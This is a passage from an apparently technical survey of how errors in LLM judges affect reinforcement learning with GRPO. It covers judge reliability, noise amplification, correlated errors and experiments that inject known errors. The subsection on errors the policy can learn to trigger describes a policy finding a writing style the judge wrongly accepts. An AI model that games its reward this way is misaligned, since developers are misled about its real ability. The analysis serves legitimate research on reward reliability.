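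When there are several right and several wrong ways to answer, the total pass rate follows the same equation multiplied by a positive factor. The right way that starts out most likely displaces the other right ones, so even a successful run ends with less variety.

The prediction needs a good deal to hold:

- The judge's error rates are the same for all right answers to a problem, and the same for all wrong ones.
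- The learning rate is small, and averages stand in for the results of individual groups.
- Training on one problem has no effect on the others.
- The policy already solves the problem some of the time, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears.
- There is no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The error rates may change during training. In that case, the sign of J at any moment gives the direction at that moment.

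The slowdown grows as the policy's pass rate nears 100%. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a judge with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect judge. For the MATH-500 judge, solving their equation numerically gives 2.2 times as many steps to go from a pass rate of 50% to 90%, 4.2 times as many to reach 99%, and about 12 times as many to reach 99.9%. With a perfect judge, the standard deviation of the rewards shrinks as the pass rate nears 100%, and dividing by it keeps the training signal strong. False negatives stop the standard deviation from shrinking, so dividing by it no longer boosts the signal. In a run with a fixed budget, this slowdown looks the same as a lower final accuracy.

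A penalty for leaving the reference model changes the end point of training. The pass rate settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and El Mansouri and colleagues proved that judge errors always make it settle lower. Their proof doesn't give the size of the drop, but in their model it is noticeable only when the penalty is strong. For a reference model with a pass rate of 50% and the MATH-500 judge, their formula gives a final pass rate of about 92.5% at a penalty weight of 0.5, compared with practically 100% for a perfect judge. At a weight of 0.1, the final pass rate is practically 100% with either judge.

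The two kinds of error can also have different effects at the same J. A lenient judge that accepts all right answers and 70% of wrong ones has a J of 0.3, as does a strict judge that rejects all wrong answers and 70% of right ones. At a pass rate of 10%, the gap in advantage is 0.68 for the lenient judge and 1.76 for the strict one. At 90%, the figures swap. Under standard GRPO, false positives should therefore do more damage on problems the policy rarely solves, and false negatives on problems it usually solves.

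This may help explain why two experiments with injected errors had different results. False positives did more harm in Rad and colleagues' coding task, where the policy started at about 13%. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, false negatives did more harm, but the task was grade-school mathematics, where small models usually start much higher. Sampling more responses per problem didn't close the gap in accuracy in the second experiment, which is evidence against "rate, not fate" at realistic budgets.

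### Graded scores

J doesn't apply directly to a judge that returns a rubric total or a win rate, because such scores have no simple right or wrong. The usual model, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treats each score as true quality plus random noise. Let V be the variance of true quality among the responses in a group, and τ² the variance of the noise. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from quality:

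$$R = \frac{V}{V + \tau^2}$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy scores, √(V + τ²). In a large group, a response whose quality is one standard deviation above average therefore gets an expected advantage of √R instead of 1.

Calling the judge m times and averaging the scores divides the noise variance by m and leaves the quality variance alone, provided the noise is independent from call to call:

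$$R_m = \frac{V}{V + \tau^2/m}$$

How much it helps to average several judge calls depends on how much the responses in a group differ in quality. Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. If true quality in the group also has a standard deviation of 0.10, one call per response gives a reliability of 0.50 and four calls give 0.80. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.02, one call gives 0.04 and four give 0.14, and reaching 0.80 would take 100 calls per response. So if the policy's responses become more alike in quality during training, a judge that was useful early on can become nearly useless later.

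*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of the chance that a response gets an advantage with the right sign. For a response one standard deviation above average in a large group, with normally distributed noise, the chance is 84% in the first group above and 58% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging four judge calls raises these chances to 98% and 66%.

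Systematic errors limit what averaging can achieve. If the judge also scores longer responses higher, and this adds variance B unrelated to quality, then the share of variance due to quality can't exceed V/(V + B), however many calls the developers average. A reliability estimate based only on repeated calls would count B as variance due to quality.

Yes/no verdicts have the same limit. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the MATH-500 judge would raise J from 0.50 to 0.67 if the judge's errors were independent from call to call, but would leave J at 0.50 if it repeated each error on every call.

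### Noise in uniform groups

Small differences in score do the most damage when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, because then only the judge's scores vary.

Suppose a policy gives eight correct answers, and the judge scores their rationales 0.78, 0.79, 0.80 (four times), 0.81 and 0.82. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.011, so the top response gets an advantage of 0.02/0.011, or about +1.8, and the bottom one gets −1.8. A correct answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets only +1. A score difference of 0.02, which could easily be noise, can therefore affect training more than correctness does. Giving the judge's score a smaller weight wouldn't help, because the weight scales the difference and the standard deviation equally and cancels.

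The cause is the division by the standard deviation, which makes the squared advantages in any group with unequal rewards add up to the group's size, whether the rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0.78 to 0.82. *RAGEN-2* (2026) calculates that, for a given amount of noise, the smallest possible mean squared error of a problem's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of that problem's rewards. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards therefore quadruples this minimum.

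A noisy yes/no judge also gives different verdicts to answers that deserve the same one. If its errors were independent, the MATH-500 judge would give eight wrong answers the same verdict only about 4% of the time. In the other 96% of cases, training would reinforce some wrong answers at the expense of others. If the errors are random, these effects cancel out over many groups, but they still make each update noisier.

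*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge that gives every response in a group the same score adds nothing to their ranking, and states that this holds approximately for nearly constant scores. The approximation is reasonable for mixed groups, where correctness supplies most of the variation. It fails in a uniform group under standard GRPO, where eight scores of 0.80 have no effect but the nearly constant scores in the example produce advantages as large as 1.8.

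Dropping the division removes this amplification. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which drops it for a different reason, that it gives some questions more influence than others. In the example, the top response's advantage would fall from 1.8 to 0.02, compared with 0.5 for a right answer in the evenly split group. The weight on the judge's score would also affect the advantage again. If that score made up 30% of the reward, the top response's advantage would be 0.006, while correctness would contribute 0.35 to a right answer's advantage in the split group.

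*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares GRPO and Dr. GRPO with DAPO, another variant, which discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. This rule works well with an answer checker, which gives identical rewards to eight right answers. If the rule were applied to a total reward that included the judge's scores, it would keep the group in the example, because that group's standard deviation is small but not zero.

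Some experimental evidence supports dropping the division. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a reward model, with and without the division. Dropping it raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing part of another test, Arena-Hard. On mathematics with an exact checker, the division made little difference, as the theory predicts for rewards without noise. But the scores came from a reward model instead of a prompted judge, and GPT-4o decided the win rates. In a version that also rewarded variety, dropping the division helped on AlpacaEval but slightly lowered the creative-writing result.

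*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a starker case in agents that rarely succeed at long tasks. When every attempt in a group failed, rewards still varied because of a small extra reward for prediction, much as they would with a judge's score. Runs were catastrophic or harmless depending on whether the algorithm divided by the standard deviation.

The amplification doesn't always ruin training. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), models recommend lists of items, and the reward depends on how many of up to 40 people named an item on the list. If one list in a group contains an item that a single person named, dividing by the standard deviation can give that list as large an advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One model's training diverged under this reward after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally, still with the division, once the developers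 controlled the length of its lists. The paper therefore describes its result as a worst case.

Dropping the division shrinks real differences in quality along with the noise, so a judge has little influence in uniform groups, where a rationale reward is supposed to help. Developers can instead use only the uniform groups that the judge splits clearly, as *Teach-to-Reason* does. They can also average repeated verdicts, though the narrow group above would need about 100 calls per response.

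### Errors shared within a group

The calculations for small groups assumed that the judge errs independently on each response. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested that assumption on 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. The graders were rule-based answer checkers, so the results may not carry over to language-model judges. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight responses with that correlation carry as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones:

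$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Eight answers to one problem tend to have the same form, so a checker that can't handle square roots may fail on all of them.

Xin argues that two overall error rates are therefore not enough to describe a checker, but notes that the correlation between errors could have another explanation. Suppose a checker never errs on half the problems and errs on 60% of responses to the other half, independently each time. Pooling all the problems gives a correlation of 0.43, even though the errors on any one problem are independent. Gupta and Joshi make the same point when they compare this result with the theory. The theory allows error rates to differ between problems, but assumes that errors are independent once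 the problem and the correctness of the response are known. Xin didn't test that assumption.

Shared errors aren't always worse than independent ones. Suppose a group has four right and four wrong answers, and the judge accepts all the right ones. If it also accepts all four wrong ones in a third of such groups, every reward in those groups is the same and the model learns nothing from them. In the other two-thirds, the judge grades every answer correctly, so training never reinforces a wrong answer. If the judge instead accepts each wrong answer independently with probability one third, J is the same but training regularly reinforces wrong answers. The figure of 1.7 therefore doesn't directly measure harm.

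Differences between problems are a more serious concern, because the average J can be positive even when J is negative on some problems. If J is 0.8 on 80% of problems and −0.4 on the other 20%, the average is 0.56, but according to the mean-field equation the policy would get steadily worse on that 20%. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows error rates to differ between problems, but the correction they tested uses one pair of rates for all of them.

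### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The theory also assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to a given problem. A policy can break this assumption by finding a kind of wrong answer that the judge nearly always accepts.

Suppose the MATH-500 judge accepts 95% of wrong answers written in some unusual style and 33% of all other wrong answers. If only 1% of wrong answers have that style at first, the overall false-positive rate is still 33.6% and J is still 0.50, so the mean-field equation predicts steady improvement. But wrong answers in the unusual style receive an average reward of 0.95, while right answers in the ordinary style receive only 0.84, so training favors the wrong answers in the unusual style. If all wrong answers came to use the unusual style, the false-positive rate would be 95% and J would be about −0.11.

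The policy could also use the style in its right answers. If the judge accepted 95% of those too, J would be zero for responses in that style, and the right ones would earn no more reward on average than the wrong ones.

How soon this happens depends on how often the policy produces the style by chance. Training can't reinforce a style that never appears in the samples, and one that appears rarely spreads slowly at first. Measuring J before training would miss the problem in either case, because the style would be too rare to affect the average. According to Gupta and Joshi, the largest gap in the field is the lack of a counterpart to the mean-field analysis for errors that depend on how a response is written and that the policy can learn to exploit.

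## How consistent judges are on fixed texts

To predict how judge errors will affect training, developers need to know how much a judge's scores vary from call to call and how often its verdicts are wrong. Researchers measure the variation by having a judge score the same text many times, and the error rate by comparing its verdicts on fixed texts with labels they trust.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score two answers to each of 29 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, 50 times per answer. Yagubyan treats differences between questions as signal and variation within questions as noise. Signal made up 55.3% of the variance in the scores, and noise made up the other 44.7%. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

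The pooled error share of 44.7% is higher than the share for either judge alone, which was about 42% for GPT-4o-mini and about 23% for GPT-4.1-mini. The pooled figure may therefore also include differences between the two judges or between the two answers.

More importantly, the 55.3% is signal between questions, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean. GRPO uses the differences between answers to the same question. In Yagubyan's data, the average gap between two such answers was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If those gaps are typical, quality contributes a variance of about 0.01 or 0.03 within a question, while noise contributes 0.36, so the reliability of a single score within a question is roughly 2% or 8%. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes this a hard test, but a policy's answers to one problem are often similar too.

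### Good average scores, poor choices

Rubric rewards also vary more between groups than within them. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that, with groups of eight, only 15.7% of the variance in rubric rewards in one domain and 17.6% in another was within groups. Some of that within-group variance was probably noise too.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested how well a judge picks the best of several responses. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all responses, the correlation between its scores and the reference scores that came with the data was 0.47. It fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores. Choosing the response that GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21%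 of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one.

Landesberg then tested five more judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation over all responses | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
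| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

For every judge, the correlation over all responses was higher than the correlation within prompts. The overall correlation also depends heavily on the test set. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the other four responses.

A small pilot resembled GRPO more closely, because one model generated all the responses to each prompt. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference scores, but its choices captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The exact figure is unreliable because the pilot had only 24 prompts and the reference scores came from another model.

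Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't fix its choices. Landesberg fitted a curve that brought the scores closer to the reference scores but kept their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23%, but the quality of the choices barely changed. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found the same limit in models that answered questions about medical images. Rescaling brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy but didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

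### A screening test for judges

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that measures the variation within prompts directly. The researchers built the Thomson models for legal, tax and journalistic work at the information company Thomson Reuters, and much of the models' reward came from judges. Before using a judge in training, the researchers had it score N completions for each of P prompts several times with identical settings.

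The judge's noise is the variance of the repeated scores for one completion, s², averaged over all completions:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}} = \frac{1}{PN}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s^2_{p,i}$$

They then calculate the spread that training would encounter, which is the variance among a prompt's completions when each has just one score. This spread, σ²_adv, contains both the stable differences between completions, σ²_comp, and the judge's noise. Subtracting the noise leaves the stable part, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) follows:

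$$\widehat{\text{SNR}}^2 = \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{comp}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} = \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{adv}}}{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

Suppose the spread is 0.013 and the noise is 0.010. The squared ratio is 0.3, and the ratio (SNR) is about 0.55. Reliability, which equals SNR²/(1 + SNR²), is 23%, meaning that stable differences account for 23% of the variance in single scores. A ratio of 1 corresponds to a reliability of 50%. If a judge's scores were unrelated to the completions it read, the ratio would be zero on average, even though the scores within each group would still differ.

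Chen and colleagues found that the ratio predicted whether a reward would rise during reinforcement learning, though they call it an imperfect diagnostic. They used it to compare judge models, prompts, levels of reasoning effort and numbers of criteria per call, and to reject setups whose scores were mostly noise, but they didn't try to maximize it.

Like any estimate based on repeated calls, the ratio counts a stable bias, such as a preference for longer answers, as signal. A rising reward wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the policy could increase its reward by writing longer answers. Chen and colleagues therefore also checked their judges against the preferences of experts in each field, and used the ratio as a cheap first filter between those checks.

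### Sampling randomness

To measure how often a verdict changes between calls, Yagubyan also had the two judges compare the two answers to each question 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. Verdicts were stable on most questions but close to evenly split on a few, so the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. For each judge, the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so some of these changes may be due to answer order rather than sampling.

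For the yes/no criteria in a rubric, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, separate noise from signal as follows. Let q be the probability that the judge says yes to a given response. The variance of single verdicts across a group is then

$$\text{Var}(\text{verdict}) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

where the first term is stable differences between responses and the second is judge noise. Suppose the judge always says yes to half the responses and always no to the rest. The variance is 0.25, all of it signal. If it instead says yes to every response with probability one half, the variance is again 0.25, but all of it is noise. One verdict per response can't distinguish these cases, so Yin and colleagues collected several.

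In one study, gpt-oss-120b, set to reason at length, judged responses that a 4-billion-parameter policy produced during training on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The judge's verdicts were unstable on more than 40% of the criteria. The share was smaller on a set of finance and law tasks.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge choose the most likely token every time, but it doesn't remove all variation. In Yagubyan's comparisons, it cut the rate of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan suspects the remaining variation comes from rounding differences and the way the provider's servers group requests.

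Yin and colleagues found that always taking the most likely token made the judge more consistent but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with sampling at high reasoning effort. A judge run this way repeats many of its errors on every call, so averaging over repeated calls can't remove them.

### Wording of the prompt

A model can weigh the evidence differently when given two prompts that ask for the same judgment. Yagubyan rewrote the comparison prompt and tested both versions on ten questions with both judges. The majority winner changed in five of the 20 question-judge pairs. The new prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so phrasing was not the only difference. Each majority came from 20 trials, so a close contest could also change winner by chance.

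Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made much smaller changes. They put typos in five words of a prompt, added three line breaks, or replaced five words with synonyms. Seven models then rated summaries, conversations, assistant replies and images with each version at temperature 0. To separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the texts, Choi and colleagues used a model from educational testing. It gives every text j a hidden quality θ_j, and the probability of a rating of k or higher under prompt version p is

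$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk}))}$$

The number α_p describes how sharply the ratings respond to quality under that version, and β_pk is the quality at which a rating of k or higher has a 50% probability. All versions share the same θ_j, so differences in α and β reflect the wording. Choi and colleagues then calculated how much the spread of quality within each rating varied between versions, and they accept a variation of up to 10%.

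No judge stayed within that limit on every criterion. For the fluency of summaries, the variation was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o-mini. Image ratings were the most sensitive, with variation from 16% to 132%. These figures are rough, since each comes from only four versions of a prompt.

More detailed instructions usually made the text judges less sensitive to wording. Asking the judge to reason before rating had mixed effects. With both changes, GPT-4o's variation on the naturalness of conversations fell from 28% to 1%. But when Choi and colleagues added the reasoning step to the detailed prompt, GPT-4o-mini's variation rose on all five conversation criteria.

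Developers usually keep the judge's prompt fixed throughout a training run, so the judge's sensitivity to prompt wording doesn't appear as variation between calls. Instead, any preference the wording produces becomes a systematic error.

### Order of the candidates

Suppose a judge picks the first of two responses in a fifth of comparisons, regardless of quality, and picks the better one 80% of the time in the rest. If the order is random, the better response wins 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of the time, so the judge's margin over a coin flip shrinks by a fifth, from 30 percentage points to 24. If the policy's response always came first, it would win 84% of comparisons when it was better and 36% when it was worse, so its score would be too high in both cases.

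In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini preferred the response labeled A on 21 of 29 questions, which Yagubyan reports as a bias toward the first position. However, Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini may have favored its own writing, since it had written every response A. GPT-4.1-mini preferred A on 17 questions, which is consistent with chance.

### Coarse and saturated scales

A judge may use only a few of the scores available to it. In Landesberg's main test, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used about 20 different values. It gave two responses to the same prompt equal scores in 67% of comparisons, while the reference scores were equal in 16%.

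GPT-5 could often tell which of two responses was better even when it had given them the same score. Landesberg had it directly compare 3,662 such pairs whose reference scores differed. It picked a winner in 98% of them and was right 78.5% of the time.

Rubric rewards produce ties too, because a short list of yes/no criteria has only a limited number of possible totals. Zhang and colleagues found ties in 26% to 64% of comparisons between responses, depending on the policy, the judge, the subject and whether the judge marked all criteria in one call. In 3% to 34% of groups, every response got the same reward.

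A tie does little harm by itself under GRPO, because it only leaves the tied responses undistinguished. Near-ties are riskier, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can turn a small chance difference into a large advantage.

Scores can also crowd together at the top of the scale. Yagubyan's two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left almost no room to show that one answer was better. During training, the smaller Thomson model's reward for clear writing rose from about 0.91 to about 0.95 out of 1. When scores are this close to the maximum, the differences within a group may become small compared with the judge's noise.

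Finer scales make ratings more reliable, up to a point. When Choi and colleagues had judges rate the naturalness of conversations, estimated reliability ranged across judges from 0.57 to 0.87 on a 3-point scale, 0.91 to 0.95 on a 5-point scale, and 0.81 to 0.95 on a 7-point scale. Reliability here means how precisely the ratings place a text on the judge's own scale of quality, which may not match a human's.

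Coarse scores can contradict the same judge's comparisons. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the response with the lower score won the direct comparison about 23% of the time. Comparisons also contradicted each other in about 15% of cases, for example when A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. As a result, a win rate against a few opponents depends partly on which opponents the program draws.

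### Missing reference answers

Without a reference answer to compare with, a judge has to find the error itself, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, tested judges on research-level mathematics. Experts wrote the problems, and the researchers collected nine model-written solutions to each, four correct and five wrong, and checked them by hand. Four judges rated each solution from 1 to 10 without access to the reference solution. The chance that a correct solution was rated above a wrong one was between 66% and 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

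Son and colleagues ran each judge 64 times on every solution, so random variation between calls can explain little of the remaining error, and most of it must come from mistakes that the judges repeat. Two scalar reward models trained for mathematics did much worse, at 34% and 21%. They rated wrong solutions above correct ones more often than not, which corresponds to a negative J. A policy trained on their scores for such problems would probably get worse.

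For some of their rewards, Chen and colleagues asked judges to grade only what they could verify. Judges without access to sources graded only the quality of the reasoning in legal answers, and separate rewards with access to documents covered factual correctness.

### Disagreement between judges

Different models can apply the same instructions differently, even if each is consistent. Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions, or 76%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51.

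Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight judges with human-reviewed labels. They started from a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims, for instance by changing a date or citing a page on the wrong subject. For each of 624 citations, the judges decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Six models proposed the labels, and a human settled the 378 of 1,248 decisions where those models disagreed.

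Kappa between judge and label ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 for relevance and from 0.58 to 0.70 for support. More expensive judges weren't consistently better. The best judges were GPT-5-mini for relevance and Claude Opus 4.6 for support, but both had also helped propose the labels, which may have raised their scores.

Many disagreements about relevance arose because the instructions for that question also asked whether the source supported the claim. The judges therefore split over sources that were on topic but contradicted the claim. Clarifying the criterion might have reduced these disagreements more than using a better judge.

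All eight judges were too strict about relevance. They accepted between 43% and 72% of the citations, while 79% were labeled relevant. On support, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini had similar F1 scores (a common summary of accuracy), 0.65 and 0.67, but made quite different errors. The published figures imply that GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47% of supported claims and accepted about 2% of unsupported ones, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% and accepted about 14%. J was therefore about 0.51 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.68 for GPT-5.4-mini, a much larger gap than in F1.

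On the cases the human had to settle, the six labeling models agreed with the human 38% to 85% of the time on relevance and 43% to 67% of the time on support. All eight judges did worse on the disputed relevance cases than on the full set.

In medicine, results from Yin and colleagues imply that, before any filtering, four judges' rubric verdicts on HealthBench agreed with three human experts roughly 69% to 89% of the time. The comparison used only 100 samples, but they came from training, so it is closer to a real run than most of these tests.

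A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests if its members make the same mistakes. Nine frontier judges together carry only about two effective votes. By the formula used earlier for errors within a group, that would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.44 between the judges' errors:

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.44} \approx 2$$

When judges' errors are this correlated, adding more judges of the same kind would help little. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.3 independent votes.

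### When the writer gets stronger

A judge's error rates also depend on which model wrote the text. Weak models tend to make obvious errors, while a strong model's wrong answers are often well organized and mostly correct. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as the models writing them became stronger. Its true-negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17, so its false-positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. If it had rejected 10% of correct answers throughout, J would have fallen from 0.58 to 0.07.

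Those answers came from different models, so the drop doesn't show how fast a judge would deteriorate as a single policy improved. But it does mean an audit of the policy's early answers can be out of date by the end of a run, so it would be sensible to repeat the audit on fresh samples.

Even an up-to-date audit can't predict the result of training. It may make a judge look worse than it is, because random errors partly cancel out over many updates, or better than it is, because the audit can miss rare kinds of text that the judge overrates and the policy learns to produce. Landesberg measured choices among fixed responses and ran no training, and Leung and colleagues likewise infer the effects on training from error rates. Measuring those effects requires training a policy on the flawed rewards and checking the result with a more reliable measure.

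## Experiments that add known errors to the reward

To isolate the effect of reward errors, researchers start from a task with a checker they trust, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests. They corrupt its verdicts by a known rule, train a policy on the corrupted rewards, and test the result with the original checker. They then compare it with a second run trained on clean rewards to measure how much the errors hurt performance. The drawback is that the errors are artificial, with random flips and keyword rules standing in for a real judge's mistakes. The main experiments also reward final answers or working code, not rationales.

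### Flipping the verdicts on whole questions

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with four sampled answers per question. For each question, with a set probability, they flipped the rewards for all four answers together, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. The model scored about 5% on MATH-500 before training. Its best score was 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. Training failed at 50%, where the reward gives no information about correctness.

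A flip rate of 40% leaves J at 0.2, so theory predicts slow progress in the right direction. Lv and colleagues saw rapid progress instead, and suspected that responses with wrong answers often contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the policy for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that". Each phrase received a fortieth of a point, and repetition was penalized. The policy's accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because it kept re-examining finished work until it ran out of room to answer.

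This makes the tolerance for flipped rewards less impressive. If a reward that ignores correctness can take the policy from 5% to 70%, at most about 5.6 points of the clean run's gain depended on rewarding right answers over wrong ones. Flipping 40% of the rewards lowered the score by 3.8 points, about two-thirds of that. The comparison is rough because these are all peak scores.

In the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from clean rewards, and its MATH-500 score fell to zero when 30% of questions had flipped rewards. J was still 0.4, so theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's weak reasoning ability before training.

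### Single responses and whole groups

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all answers to a question together because they expected that flipping single answers would only slow training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two and found that flipping single answers did more damage. Their policies wrote 16 short Python programs per problem, and the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Plesner and colleagues flipped test results at a rate of 10% in four patterns and measured the share of tests passed on 90 other problems.

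| What each flip covers | Qwen3 8B, best score | GLM4 9B, best score |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests, for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of these figures come from one or two runs, but in both models the flips that covered whole groups cost less.

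The algebra of GRPO helps explain why. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage exactly. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage of each response is

$$\mathbb{E}[A'_i] = (1-p)A_i + p(-A_i) = (1-2p)A_i$$

so the group's ranking survives on average. Flips of single responses scramble the ranking instead. Consider a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards and one right answer, whose clean advantage is 2.65. At a flip rate of 10%, its advantage averages 2.12 if the flips cover whole groups and about 1.86 if they strike each response independently. The average rewards are the same in both cases. But 10% of groups contain a wrong verdict in the first case and 57% in the second.

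Judge noise is closer to the more damaging pattern, because each response usually gets its own call to the judge. But most of the repeated runs tested the milder pattern, whole-group flips. In those runs, Qwen3 8B's average score late in training was 0.890 with clean rewards, 0.884 at a flip rate of 20%, 0.870 at 30% and 0.806 at 40%. Given the uncertainty, the effect at 20% could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

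Two features of the task also made the errors less harmful. First, Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up (roughly 33 times per problem, based on their batch size), so most errors on a problem cancelled out. They would not cancel out this way with a judge that repeats its mistakes. Second, the penalty for leaving out the code block was never corrupted, so the policy could always learn to finish its answer in the right format.

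Experiments with whole-group errors can't show whether false positives or false negatives do more harm. Plesner and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two rates, with one random draw per group for each kind of error. If only one kind occurs, every program in the group gets the same test score, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. If both occur, the ranking reverses, and correct programs score below incorrect ones. With 30% false negatives and 5% false positives, 66.5% of groups keep their ranking, 32% lose it and 1.5% reverse it, and swapping the two rates gives the same percentages.

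### Losses under a fixed budget

El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual responses and found much larger losses in some models, from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points.

| Policy and task | False positives, false negatives | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, grade-school problems | 10%, 20% | 74.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, grade-school problems | 40%, 50% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
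| Llama-3.2-1B, grade-school problems | 40%, 50% | 65.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition problems | 10%, 20% | 52.2% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition problems | 30%, 40% | 52.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition problems | 10%, 20% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, competition problems | 30%, 40% | 52.8% | 52.6% |

The last two rows are odd because the heavier errors did less harm. This may be due to variation between runs, or training may have added little to this model.

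The training setup probably explains part of the losses. These runs used Dr. GRPO, and with 40% false positives and 50% false negatives J is only 0.1, so a run of fixed length may stop long before the policy has learned what it could. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also constrained the policies. The runs also omitted GRPO's clipping rule. Gupta and Joshi point out that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about 6 points.

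### Wrong answer keys

An exact checker still gives wrong rewards if the answer key is wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case with a dataset whose labels were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that earlier researchers had treated as wrong. They found that 16.4% of these labels were actually correct, because some problems had several valid answers and the checker had missed some equivalent forms. They removed those problems and trained the same model on the remaining 12,769.

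The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained with every label wrong than when trained with clean labels. A reward that only checked whether the answer was in a box led to about the same score as the all-wrong labels. Averaged over several benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

J shows how these errors differ from random flips. A wrong key rejects every right answer, so its false-negative rate is 100%. If a is the share of wrong answers that happen to match the key, then

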